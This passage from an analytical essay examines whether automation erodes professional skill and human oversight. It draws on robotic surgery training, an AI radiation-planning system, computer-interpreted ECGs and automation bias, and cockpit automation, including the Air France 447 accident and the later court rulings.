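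Beane's main evidence comes from *Shadow Learning* (2018). He spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals, where he watched 94 operations lasting 478 hours (*Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, 2022). He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 other leading teaching hospitals and residents those surgeons rated as high-performing or average. The usual way of learning worked well for open surgery, but only a small minority of residents became competent with robots.

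That minority learned by irregular means, which Beane called *shadow learning* because residents did it out of the limelight. The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* sets out three practices:

- Some residents concentrated on robotics early, at the expense of general medical training.
- Some practised at length on simulators and studied recorded operations on YouTube, although the profession prized learning in real procedures.
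- Many operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision.

Urology residents, for example, rotated into departments where the senior surgeons were less skilled with the robot. Those surgeons assumed the residents had trained with the best, let them operate, and sometimes asked their advice. The surgeons were also less able to notice when a resident's work fell short, so they were a weak check on operations for which they were responsible, much as the inexperienced radiologists were at Suburban.

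Residents who succeeded at shadow learning became highly specialised in robotics, but most were heading for jobs that required general skills. Other residents had to learn both open and robotic methods in a curriculum with too little time for both, and often mastered neither. The robot therefore contributed to never-skilling in robotic surgery and made it harder to train residents in open surgery.

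Beane judged residents' competence from observation and senior surgeons' ratings, and did not follow their later patients. His doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, compared operations on well-maintained robots with operations on an unreliable, poorly maintained one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot, because staff did extra work to compensate for its faults. But those teams included surgeons who already knew how to operate, so the result does not show that residents with 15 minutes of practice could do the same.

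Hospitals could have trained surgeons differently with the same robot. A senior surgeon could let a trainee take the controls for an hour, though the operation would take longer and carry more risk. Employers face a similar choice about hiring junior software developers. Hiring fewer of them saves money immediately, and any resulting shortage of experts appears only later.

Beane gives an example from investment banking in which keeping juniors involved improved oversight of software directly. At one firm that the researcher Callen Anthony studied, junior analysts pulled financial data from automated systems, and only the senior partners worked on the valuations. One group ignored this division and had juniors and partners do the analysis together. This was slower and introduced hard-to-catch mistakes. But the group also discovered that software packages everyone had treated as interchangeable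 sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars, which analysts who only fetched the data might never have noticed.

### "Intuition rust" in cancer treatment

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that does part of the professional's own reasoning. In radiation oncology, each cancer patient needs a plan that delivers enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy organs. Dosimetrists draw up the plans, and medical physicists look after the machines and help refine the dose. The commercial system, called RadPlan in the paper, generates a first plan for these staff to review and adjust.

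The researchers followed RadPlan's first 12 months of routine use at a North American hospital system with five sites. Their 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. They held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, logged use of RadPlan, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while working. They sorted 63 hours of transcripts into themes.

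RadPlan made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some staff said they were approving plans too quickly. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that in complex cases, the inner alarm that used to go off when something was wrong with a plan now went off less often. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they were not perfect. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

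Almost all of these are self-reports. Ehsan and colleagues did observe one change in behaviour. A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. This is a loss of practice, the second step of the argument, and people can practise less for months before their skill declines. The closest the researchers came to measuring skill was an informal workshop exercise that asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to plan without the AI. The dosimetrists finished but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong because the exercise involved only a couple of people, had no timed baseline and didn't score the quality of their plans. Someone who plans more slowly may also still be able to spot a bad plan.

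The study also had no comparison group, so staff at a hospital without RadPlan might have reported similar doubts. During the year, after staff raised concerns, the researchers added a log to the system showing which colleagues had changed or overridden earlier plans, and why. Participants said it helped them resist following the AI blindly and kept their manual skills sharper. Adding the log makes it harder to say what a year of RadPlan alone would have done. The reporting is also loose in places. For example, the paper quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14 but lists only 12. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings come from one field and that later studies will have to quantify how fast skills degrade.

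The participants had reasons both to understate and to overstate their loss of skill. Few specialists enjoy admitting that they have become worse at their job, which makes the admissions more credible. But staff also feared that managers would use the AI to cut posts, and evidence that human skill was valuable and under threat helped them argue against cuts. One team used the new log to prevent a staff reduction. An oncologist said the log had also helped the team catch 23 violations of dose limits in one month that the AI had missed. If the number is right, these clinicians were still doing useful checking, but their catch rate is unknown because nobody counted the violations that both they and the AI missed.

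No one reported harm to a patient, so the study does not show who would be blamed for it. Staff asked who would be legally responsible if the AI failed, and an administrator replied that whoever was responsible would need the right to veto the system without retaliation. Without that right, the person could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

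Experience seemed to affect how staff used RadPlan. Senior staff knew when to distrust it, and one oncologist ignored it altogether for a patient with unusual anatomy. Some less experienced staff trusted it even in complex cases. This resembles Bainbridge's worry that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, but Ehsan and colleagues did not test the two groups on the same plans. A stronger study would give both groups the same plans, some with planted errors, and repeat the test as the system became routine.

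A few people had found ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The bet is clever because people have to form their own judgement before they see the output. These were personal habits, though. When a physicist argued for protected manual practice time, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

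### The reply from laparoscopic surgery

Surgeons have worried about lost skills before. In laparoscopic surgery, which became common well before surgical robots, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled fearing that younger colleagues trained this way would be helpless when something went wrong, because "They don't know how to open the abdomen." Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports Chehade saying that the technique improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the patient, and that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer needed the old skill.

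An invented example shows how this could be right even if the skill did fade. Suppose that 5 in every 100 operations require the surgeon to open the abdomen, and that surgeons in good practice mishandle 10% of these emergencies. That is 0.5 bad outcomes per 100 operations. If surgeons out of practice mishandle 40%, the number rises to 2. If better technique then cuts the emergencies to 1 in 100, the unpractised surgeons produce only 0.4 bad outcomes, fewer than the practised ones did at the start. But until technique improves, which could take 15 or 20 years, patients face four times the original risk.

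Chehade was sharing a recollection at a conference, and he gave no figures on how often surgeons still have to open an abdomen or how well they do it. He also said that people had to work towards solutions to such problems. His argument also depends on trainees becoming good at the new technique, but Beane's residents often did not. A hospital cannot safely let the old skill go if most of its trainees are failing to learn the new one.

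Laparoscopic surgeons also still use their hands and their knowledge of anatomy every day, even if they rarely make a large cut, while a dosimetrist who accepts RadPlan's first suggestion practises much less of the original job. A surgeon can see heavy bleeding on the screen and call a colleague who knows how to open the abdomen, but a clinician who approves a flawed radiation plan may not notice the flaw and so have no reason to call anyone.

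## Computer-read electrocardiograms

The hospital staff who worried about RadPlan had used it for a year, while doctors have used computer-read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for about fifty. Most ECG machines now print a diagnosis beside the tracing. The programs that produce it are older than modern AI and many follow fixed rules, but a doctor who signs the printed reading is in much the same position as one who approves an AI system's output.

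### How the software reads a tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve views, called leads. A normal heartbeat appears as a small bump, called the P wave, when the upper chambers activate, then a tall spike when the lower chambers activate, and another bump when the lower chambers recover. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver, so the P waves disappear and the beats come at irregular intervals. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

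The software converts the signal into numbers, finds where each wave starts and stops, measures heights and intervals, and uses the measurements to make a diagnosis. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history of the technique, describes two ways of making that diagnosis. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as whether the spike in a certain lead is taller than 1.5 millivolts. Others calculate probabilities. In a European comparison published in 1991, the rule-based programs agreed better with a panel of eight cardiologists, while the probability-based programs agreed better with diagnoses based on other clinical evidence. If a patient has thickened heart muscle but a normal-looking tracing, a program that prints "normal" agrees with the cardiologists but is wrong about the patient. A program's error rate therefore depends on which diagnoses researchers check it against.

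Hubert Pipberger began the first attempt to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) automatically in Washington in 1957, and a Glasgow hospital had a routine system by about 1971. According to *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*, Marquette's 12SL, introduced in 1980, was the first commercial program built into an ECG recorder. Computers processed an estimated 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983 (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989, *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*). By 2018, they were reading more than 100 million a year there (Smulyan, 2018).

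Smulyan says the software saves doctors time and reads most normal tracings accurately but gets many abnormal ones wrong, sometimes critically. Emergency Medicine Cases, a teaching site, cites a study in which the computer was right about 95% of normal rhythms but only 53.5% of other rhythms. The site also notes that the software cannot compare a tracing with the patient's earlier ones or consider the patient's condition. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found mistakes in about 39% of readings from one device. Their 526 patients all had cardiovascular complaints, and the same device would probably have a much lower error rate in a health check of young adults.

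### Who caught the errors

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 tracings that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation and found that 442 of the labels (19%) were wrong. The errors affected 382 of the 1,085 patients. The doctor who ordered the ECG corrected the mistake for 290 of these patients (76%) but not for the other 92.

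Because of uncorrected errors, doctors gave 39 patients inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and sent 90 for unnecessary tests. In 43 cases the false reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation, which could affect a patient's care for years.

Doctors in Swedish primary care caught fewer errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined six months of tracings from 31 health centres. The software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter, a related rhythm, in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. In the 77 of those cases where patient records showed the doctor's conclusion, doctors had corrected 41 errors (53%) and accepted 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, although the records showed no major bleeding.

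Despite the lower catch rate, a smaller share of the Swedish patients were left with a false diagnosis, 36 of 988 (3.6%) compared with 92 of 1,085 (8.5%) in Bogun's sample. The Swedish figure would be 4.9% if doctors also accepted all 12 errors for which Lindow and colleagues found no recorded interpretation. The comparison is rough because Bogun's patients had about two tracings each, and so more chances of a wrong label. But it fits the example of the invented accountancy firm, whose clients could be better off with good software and weak checking than with worse software and strong checking.

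The Swedish catch rate is not evidence of skill erosion either. Lindow and colleagues say that nobody can expect deep ECG expertise from doctors who need such broad knowledge, and that several of the errors were hard to spot. Better software may also eliminate the easy errors first, which would lower the catch rate even if doctors were as skilled as ever. But a careful reader could have spotted some of the errors. In one tracing, a patient's moving left leg produced ripples that the software labeled as flutter. The lead that measures only between the two arms showed no ripples, which revealed the mistake.

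In nine cases the Swedish doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. The region therefore had specialists who could catch these errors, if a doctor thought to ask.

Both studies started from tracings that the software had labelled abnormal, so they could not count the cases of atrial fibrillation it missed. A study quoted by Dr. Smith's ECG Blog included some missed cases by running a second program, a neural network, on 24,123 tracings and sampling those that either program labelled atrial fibrillation. When the older program was wrong, the reading after a physician's review was right only 62% of the time.

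### Experiments with right and wrong readings

A doctor who accepts a wrong computer diagnosis might have made the same mistake without it. To measure the computer's influence, researchers have to compare doctors' readings with and without its diagnosis. Tsai and colleagues did this in a randomised trial that Lindow and colleagues summarise. Each resident read one set of tracings with the computer's diagnosis and an equally difficult set without it.

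| Computer's diagnosis | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

Wrong advice did less harm than the catch rate alone would indicate. Residents misread 52% of the tracings when they saw a wrong diagnosis and would have misread 43% without it. Most of these errors were therefore due to limited skill in reading ECGs, and automation bias added 9 percentage points. A correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 15 points, so the software would have to be wrong more than about 62% of the time before these residents did better without it.

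Another experiment, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), found a larger effect. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties read 100 tracings with no computer diagnosis, with a single diagnosis that was deliberately wrong half the time, and with four diagnoses of which one was right. A later analysis of the 9,000 readings found that a wrong computer diagnosis reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so doctors cannot rely on feeling unsure to know when to look again. Radiologists are also less accurate when AI gives them wrong advice on mammograms.

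Seeing four possible diagnoses improved the fellows' accuracy, even though three were wrong. They had to compare the options with the tracing, whereas they could accept a single diagnosis without checking it. But one of the four was always right, which no real program can guarantee.

A wrong computer diagnosis can also influence a doctor who appears to have ignored it. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes a trial in which 105 residents read the same ECG, some with a false computer warning that the heart was short of blood. The warning did not significantly change how they interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who did not. A study that counted only corrected readings would have missed this effect, though its size may not generalise because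 the trial used only one tracing.

Grauer and colleagues tested whether forming an opinion before seeing the computer's diagnosis protects readers. Two primary care doctors and two ECG experts read 115 tracings unaided, then saw the computer's diagnosis and could revise their own. The primary care doctors changed their reading of 45% of the tracings and the experts 39%. Of the primary care doctors' changes, 90% moved towards the computer's reading, but only 50% moved towards the experts', while 17% moved away from the experts' and the rest were unclear. About half of all the changes were clinically unimportant, but 14 of the primary care doctors' changes were important, and 11 of those concerned a possible heart attack. The computer was an unsafe guide to heart attacks because it gave no strong warning on three of the eight tracings that showed a probable or definite one. The primary care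 doctors overlooked none of the eight, although they sometimes described the attack as only possible or of unknown age.

*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, and its results favour the software. The 892 participants ranged from medical students and nurses to doctors training in cardiology. Each read 30 tracings without the computer's report, then the same 30 in a new order with it. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points overall and 13 among physicians. Every group improved, including the cardiology trainees, who gained about 11 points. Readers also took 52 seconds less per tracing.

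Everyone read the tracings unaided first, so familiarity may explain part of the gain in speed and accuracy. Kashou and colleagues also measured the average effect of the computer's reports, which can be positive even if incorrect reports do harm. Their result is therefore compatible with the trials that found automation bias, and it is a good reason not to respond to that bias by removing the printed reading.

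### What a falling rate of changes means

Hospitals know how often doctors changed the computer's readings, but rarely how many of those readings were wrong. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the computer's first version with the physician's final one for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, from 2011 to 2023. The hospital used a series of later versions of Marquette's 12SL software. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports overall, and the rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023.

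Either better software or weaker checking could produce that fall. For illustration, if physicians changed only wrong readings and caught 90% of them in 2011–12, the program's error rate then was about 47%. The table shows two ways of reaching the 2023 figure.

| Scenario | Readings wrong | Errors caught | Reports changed | Reports still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 47% | 90% | 42% | 5% |
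| 2023, software improved | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 2023, checking weakened | 47% | 39% | 18% | 29% |

The rate of changes is the same in both cases, but patients are safer than before in one, and more than a quarter of signed reports are wrong in the other.

Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the decline. Physicians did change a smaller share of reports from newer versions, but the yearly figures show that software cannot be the whole explanation. In 2015–16, version 22 produced 88% of the readings and physicians changed 47.6% of reports. In 2019–20, version 22 still produced 65% and the next version only 14%, yet physicians changed just 21.7% of reports. Even if they had accepted every reading from the new version, its 14% share could not account for the drop. Different doctors or editing habits, an easier mix of tracings, or less careful checking could have contributed,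 and the study could not account for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice.

The count also included any change in wording, so it doesn't separate stylistic edits from corrections. Chiu and colleagues excluded reports that no physician had reviewed. Eight physicians read more than half of the ECGs in the sample. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36. The least experienced group may have checked less thoroughly or made fewer unnecessary edits.

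The specific changes physicians made are better evidence that they were checking the software's reports. They deleted "anterior infarct", a sign of damage to the front of the heart, from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. Their most common addition was a warning about a prolonged electrical interval that the software had missed. The study did not recheck the reports that physicians left unchanged, so we don't know what share of the software's errors they caught.

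### Over-reading

Because the software makes errors, cardiologists adopted a rule that a qualified physician should review every computer reading and confirm or correct it. They call this review *over-reading*, and it is still necessary. The Institute of Health Economics' *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms*, a Canadian assessment, found no conclusive evidence that a computer could replace a skilled reader, although the best programs may match people on normal tracings. In *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, a 2021 Japanese task force still considered the software's accuracy unsatisfactory to specialists after half a century of improvement.

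A hospital's over-readers see individual electrocardiograms, unlike the standard-setting elite that Freidson described, and they stay in practice by reading thousands of them. Few Swedish health centres could routinely get such review. Even in hospitals, the bedside doctor may have to act on the printed reading before an over-reader sees it, so a correction can arrive after treatment has begun.

American payment rules give physicians a reason to keep interpreting electrocardiograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays for a physician's written interpretation separately from the recording. Physicians earn the fee for a signed report whether they studied the tracing for two minutes or glanced at it, so billing records are not evidence of careful checking.

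Liability also stays with people. A printed diagnosis is advice to the physician, and the usual question in a malpractice case is whether the physician took reasonable care. When one doctor acts on a wrong printout and another later confirms it, both may be liable. Neither fits Elish's term "moral crumple zone" very well, because both had the tracing in front of them and the authority to overrule the computer. A junior doctor whose training never covered the rhythm fits the term better.

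Hospitals have not always agreed on who is qualified to over-read. *No pattern seen in survey for overreader qualifications* (Guthrie and Singleton, 1990) surveyed hospital physician executives, only 28% of whom replied. American cardiology societies have since set a standard of 500 supervised readings in training and 100 a year afterwards, according to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*. But *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research up to 2002, found no evidence-based minimum number of readings to acquire or keep the skill. The figure of 100 a year is a professional judgement, and it is not known whether doctors who read only 50 a year lose skill.

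Lindow and colleagues suggest a more targeted check, in which skilled readers review the ECG at the specialist service to which Sweden refers every patient who starts anticoagulants. Some false diagnoses were already found there or at follow-up, including 5 of the 12 that had led to unnecessary anticoagulants. The check would protect patients from needless treatment without requiring every family doctor to become an expert, but it would not help anyone whose atrial fibrillation the software had missed.

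### Whether doctors have become worse at reading ECGs

Doctors' unaided reading of ECGs is poor enough to be a concern. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants, in which average accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and doctors training in cardiology. This rise with experience is consistent with practice building skill, although people who are good at reading ECGs may also be more likely to choose cardiology. A 2025 Saudi study, *Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competency of Primary Health Care Physicians*, also found generally poor competence. Participating doctors said that practical, case-based teaching was the most useful way to learn and that a shortage of it was the most common obstacle.

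These data measure how well groups of people read ECGs at one time, and don't show a decline caused by automation. A low score could mean that doctors lost the skill, that they never learned it, or that ECGs have always been hard to read. Evidence from the 1980s, when computer readings were still fairly new, gives some support to the third explanation. In Grauer's study, the two experts reading unaided agreed completely on only 22% of the tracings, although most of their disagreements were clinically unimportant.

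Grauer and colleagues expected the software to make doctors better readers over time, since every tracing would come with a second opinion to learn from. That is the opposite of never-skilling, and after more than thirty years neither prediction has been well tested. Researchers could start with the database kept by the European project behind the 1991 comparison, which contains tracings from 1,220 patients with documented conditions, along with the opinions of eight cardiologists. They could ask cardiologists who trained with computer readings to interpret the same tracings unaided. If this group scored lower than the original eight, it would be the first direct evidence of a decline, though it would not prove that the software was responsible, because training has changed in other ways.

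## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Evidence on whether automation erodes skill is better for airline pilots than for doctors who read ECGs, because researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator and see what pilots do without it. Accident investigators have also documented the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the automation suddenly disengaged and the crew was not ready to take control.

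### What the automation took over

To fly an airliner by hand, a pilot scans the instruments and moves the controls to hold a heading, altitude and speed. The pilot also has to keep track of where the aircraft is, what the chart requires next and whether the instruments are working. Modern cockpits automate most of this:

- The *flight director* works out which control movements the aircraft needs and displays them as bars for the pilot to follow.
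- The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls and set the engine power.
- The *flight management computer* stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg.
- An alerting system watches for failures and often recommends what to do about them.

The crew still programs the route, supervises these systems and takes over when they fail. Under standard procedures, pilots should also keep track of the computer's work, for example by making their own rough calculation of where to begin the descent. This gives them practice that they miss if they program the route and stop thinking about it.

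### What pilots could still do without it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with flight management computers. In a NASA simulator, each flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoning a landing and climbing away). A copilot working for the researchers did routine tasks on request but did not point out problems.

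The researchers tested hand control by removing automation in steps while the flight management computer kept supplying the route. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went well off course. The table gives the share of assignments with an error during the arrival.

| Automation in use | Course | Speed | Altitude |
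|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, autothrottle and flight director | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Autothrottle and flight director | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| None of the three | 2% | 15% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although with 16 pilots the study could have missed a real one. In the missed approach, pilots made speed errors on 38% of assignments when they hand-flew with the flight director and 6% when they flew without it. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with everything switched off, so the pilots had kept their hand control with very little practice.

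The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer and its map. They used radio beacons, which all had trained on but none had practised with recently. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged where to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading after abandoning it, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart.

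The researchers also disabled the failure alerts and introduced three instrument faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the system that measures airspeed, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

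These results matter for oversight because a pilot needs an independent idea of where the aircraft should be to notice that the computer is taking it somewhere else. Good hand-flying skills help only after the pilot has noticed. The pilots did badly at building and updating this mental picture, which Casner told Inside Science is "flat-out intellectual work".

The study did not directly measure a decline, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had neither earlier scores nor a comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. Some of the navigation tasks may also have been harder than the hand-flying tasks. A 1971 experiment that they describe provides better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand control held up well, but memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated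 significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit.

Inattention may explain why those hours do not maintain the mental skills. Casner's pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This is consistent with inattentive supervision eroding skill, but one session cannot show whether the inattention or the loss of skill came first.

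### The loss of Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the floor of the Atlantic.

About three and a half hours after take-off, the captain went to rest and left two copilots at the controls of an Airbus A330. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called *alternate law*, which lacks the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

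| Time since autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot flying takes control and raises the nose. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. He soon notices that the aircraft is climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend. |
| 0:31 | The speed display on the left side is working again. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot flying selects full power and raises the nose again. The aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet. |
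| 1:32 | The other copilot takes control, but his colleague takes it back almost immediately. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is in a stall at about 35,000 feet, falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds, the stall warning stops. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The stall warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalling. The system is designed to reject measurements of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and it cannot give a warning without them. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose, which was the wrong response but silenced the warning again.

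### What the investigators attributed to crew, training and design

The BEA found that the copilot's control movements were excessive and put the aircraft into a climb it could not sustain. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, although both knew they had lost the airspeed readings. Neither mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded continuously, and nobody in the cockpit ever identified the stall.

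The BEA found that the copilots had never practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and had little exposure to stalls. Their training nonetheless met the regulations, which did not require teamwork training for two copilots flying without the captain. The BEA also doubted that airline training in general built and maintained the skills needed to recognise a stall.

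The cockpit design made the problem harder to diagnose. The crew received no clear message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent, and had no instrument showing the wing's angle to the air. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, which may have led the crew to believe their actions were right. The design only half followed Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, because it made the disconnection obvious but not its cause.

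The BEA also criticised how the industry learned from earlier incidents. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, and Air France had begun replacing them, starting with one aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. But the organisations concentrated on the equipment and missed that crews in the earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. Because those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, the organisations considered the risk under control.

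The BEA's findings on high-altitude handling in the flight 447 accident fit never-skilling better than skill erosion, which commentators often cite, because the copilots had never learned that skill. The left-seat copilot's record also suggests limited practice, with only nine landings in 204 hours of flying over the previous six months. An internal Air France safety review, which the BEA quotes, found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. Neither fact shows that these copilots had once been better. The accident is also stronger evidence about taking over from automation than about checking its output, since the autopilot gave up control and did not make an error for the crew to catch.

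### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses flight 447 as one of its main examples of a moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame for a failure and this protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish argues that aviation rules encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flying the computers do. Regulators certify an autopilot on the assumption that a pilot can take over within a specified time. If the autopilot disconnects as designed and the pilot fails to cope, no certified part has malfunctioned, so the pilot's response seems to be the only failure. American news reports on the BEA's findings accordingly emphasised the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned the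 known problem with the probes only in the second half of its story.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has worked out the causes.

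The term only partly fits the crew of flight 447. After the autopilot disconnected, the copilots were flying the aircraft, and the BEA found that the control surfaces responded to their inputs throughout. Elish also accepts that they had enough information to react. But they could not control the earlier decisions about the probes, the stall warning and their own training. It is accurate to blame the copilots for the nose-up inputs, but not to leave out the people who made those decisions.

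### The criminal case

The French courts took almost 17 years to decide whether Air France and Airbus shared the blame, and they changed direction several times. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, and a chamber of the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, according to a chronology from the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made some imprudent errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The ruling shows how accountability diffusion can work, with a court recognising errors by several parties but holding none of them responsible for the deaths.

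Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum. A summary of its findings, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not display a message explaining the cause of the failure.
- It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
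- It classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major" when the higher category, "hazardous", would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew.

The court faulted Air France for inadequate training and for failing to learn from similar incidents that its crews had reported in 2008 and 2009. It held that each of these failures had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

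France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court's view was that better information and training would have allowed the pilots to react correctly, so the ruling does not mean that they made no mistakes. The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) and said it had always been unacceptable to place sole responsibility on the crew.

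The conviction may not stand, as both companies have announced appeals to the Cour de Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus (2026) said the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the public prosecutor's submissions. AeroXplorer's *After 17 Years and Two Trials* reports that no individual has faced prosecution, and quotes a Brazilian victims' representative who was outraged that no executive had to answer for the deaths. For now, responsibility rests with the two companies and not with the crew, but for most of the 17 years since the crash no court had held anyone responsible.

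### Whether practice rules work

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advised airlines in 2013 to encourage hand flying when conditions were suitable. In 2022 it published fuller guidance on manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation. Neither document is binding, but a separate 2013 FAA rule made some simulator exercises compulsory, including recovery from a full stall and flight with unreliable airspeed. The BEA had asked European regulators for regular exercises in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude.

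These exercises address gaps that the accident exposed, but there is little evidence on how well they preserve skill. In Casner's study, recent hand-flying practice was not significantly associated with performance during arrivals and approaches. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, and they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may be having pilots rehearse a few familiar failures, which prepares them for those failures but not for new ones.

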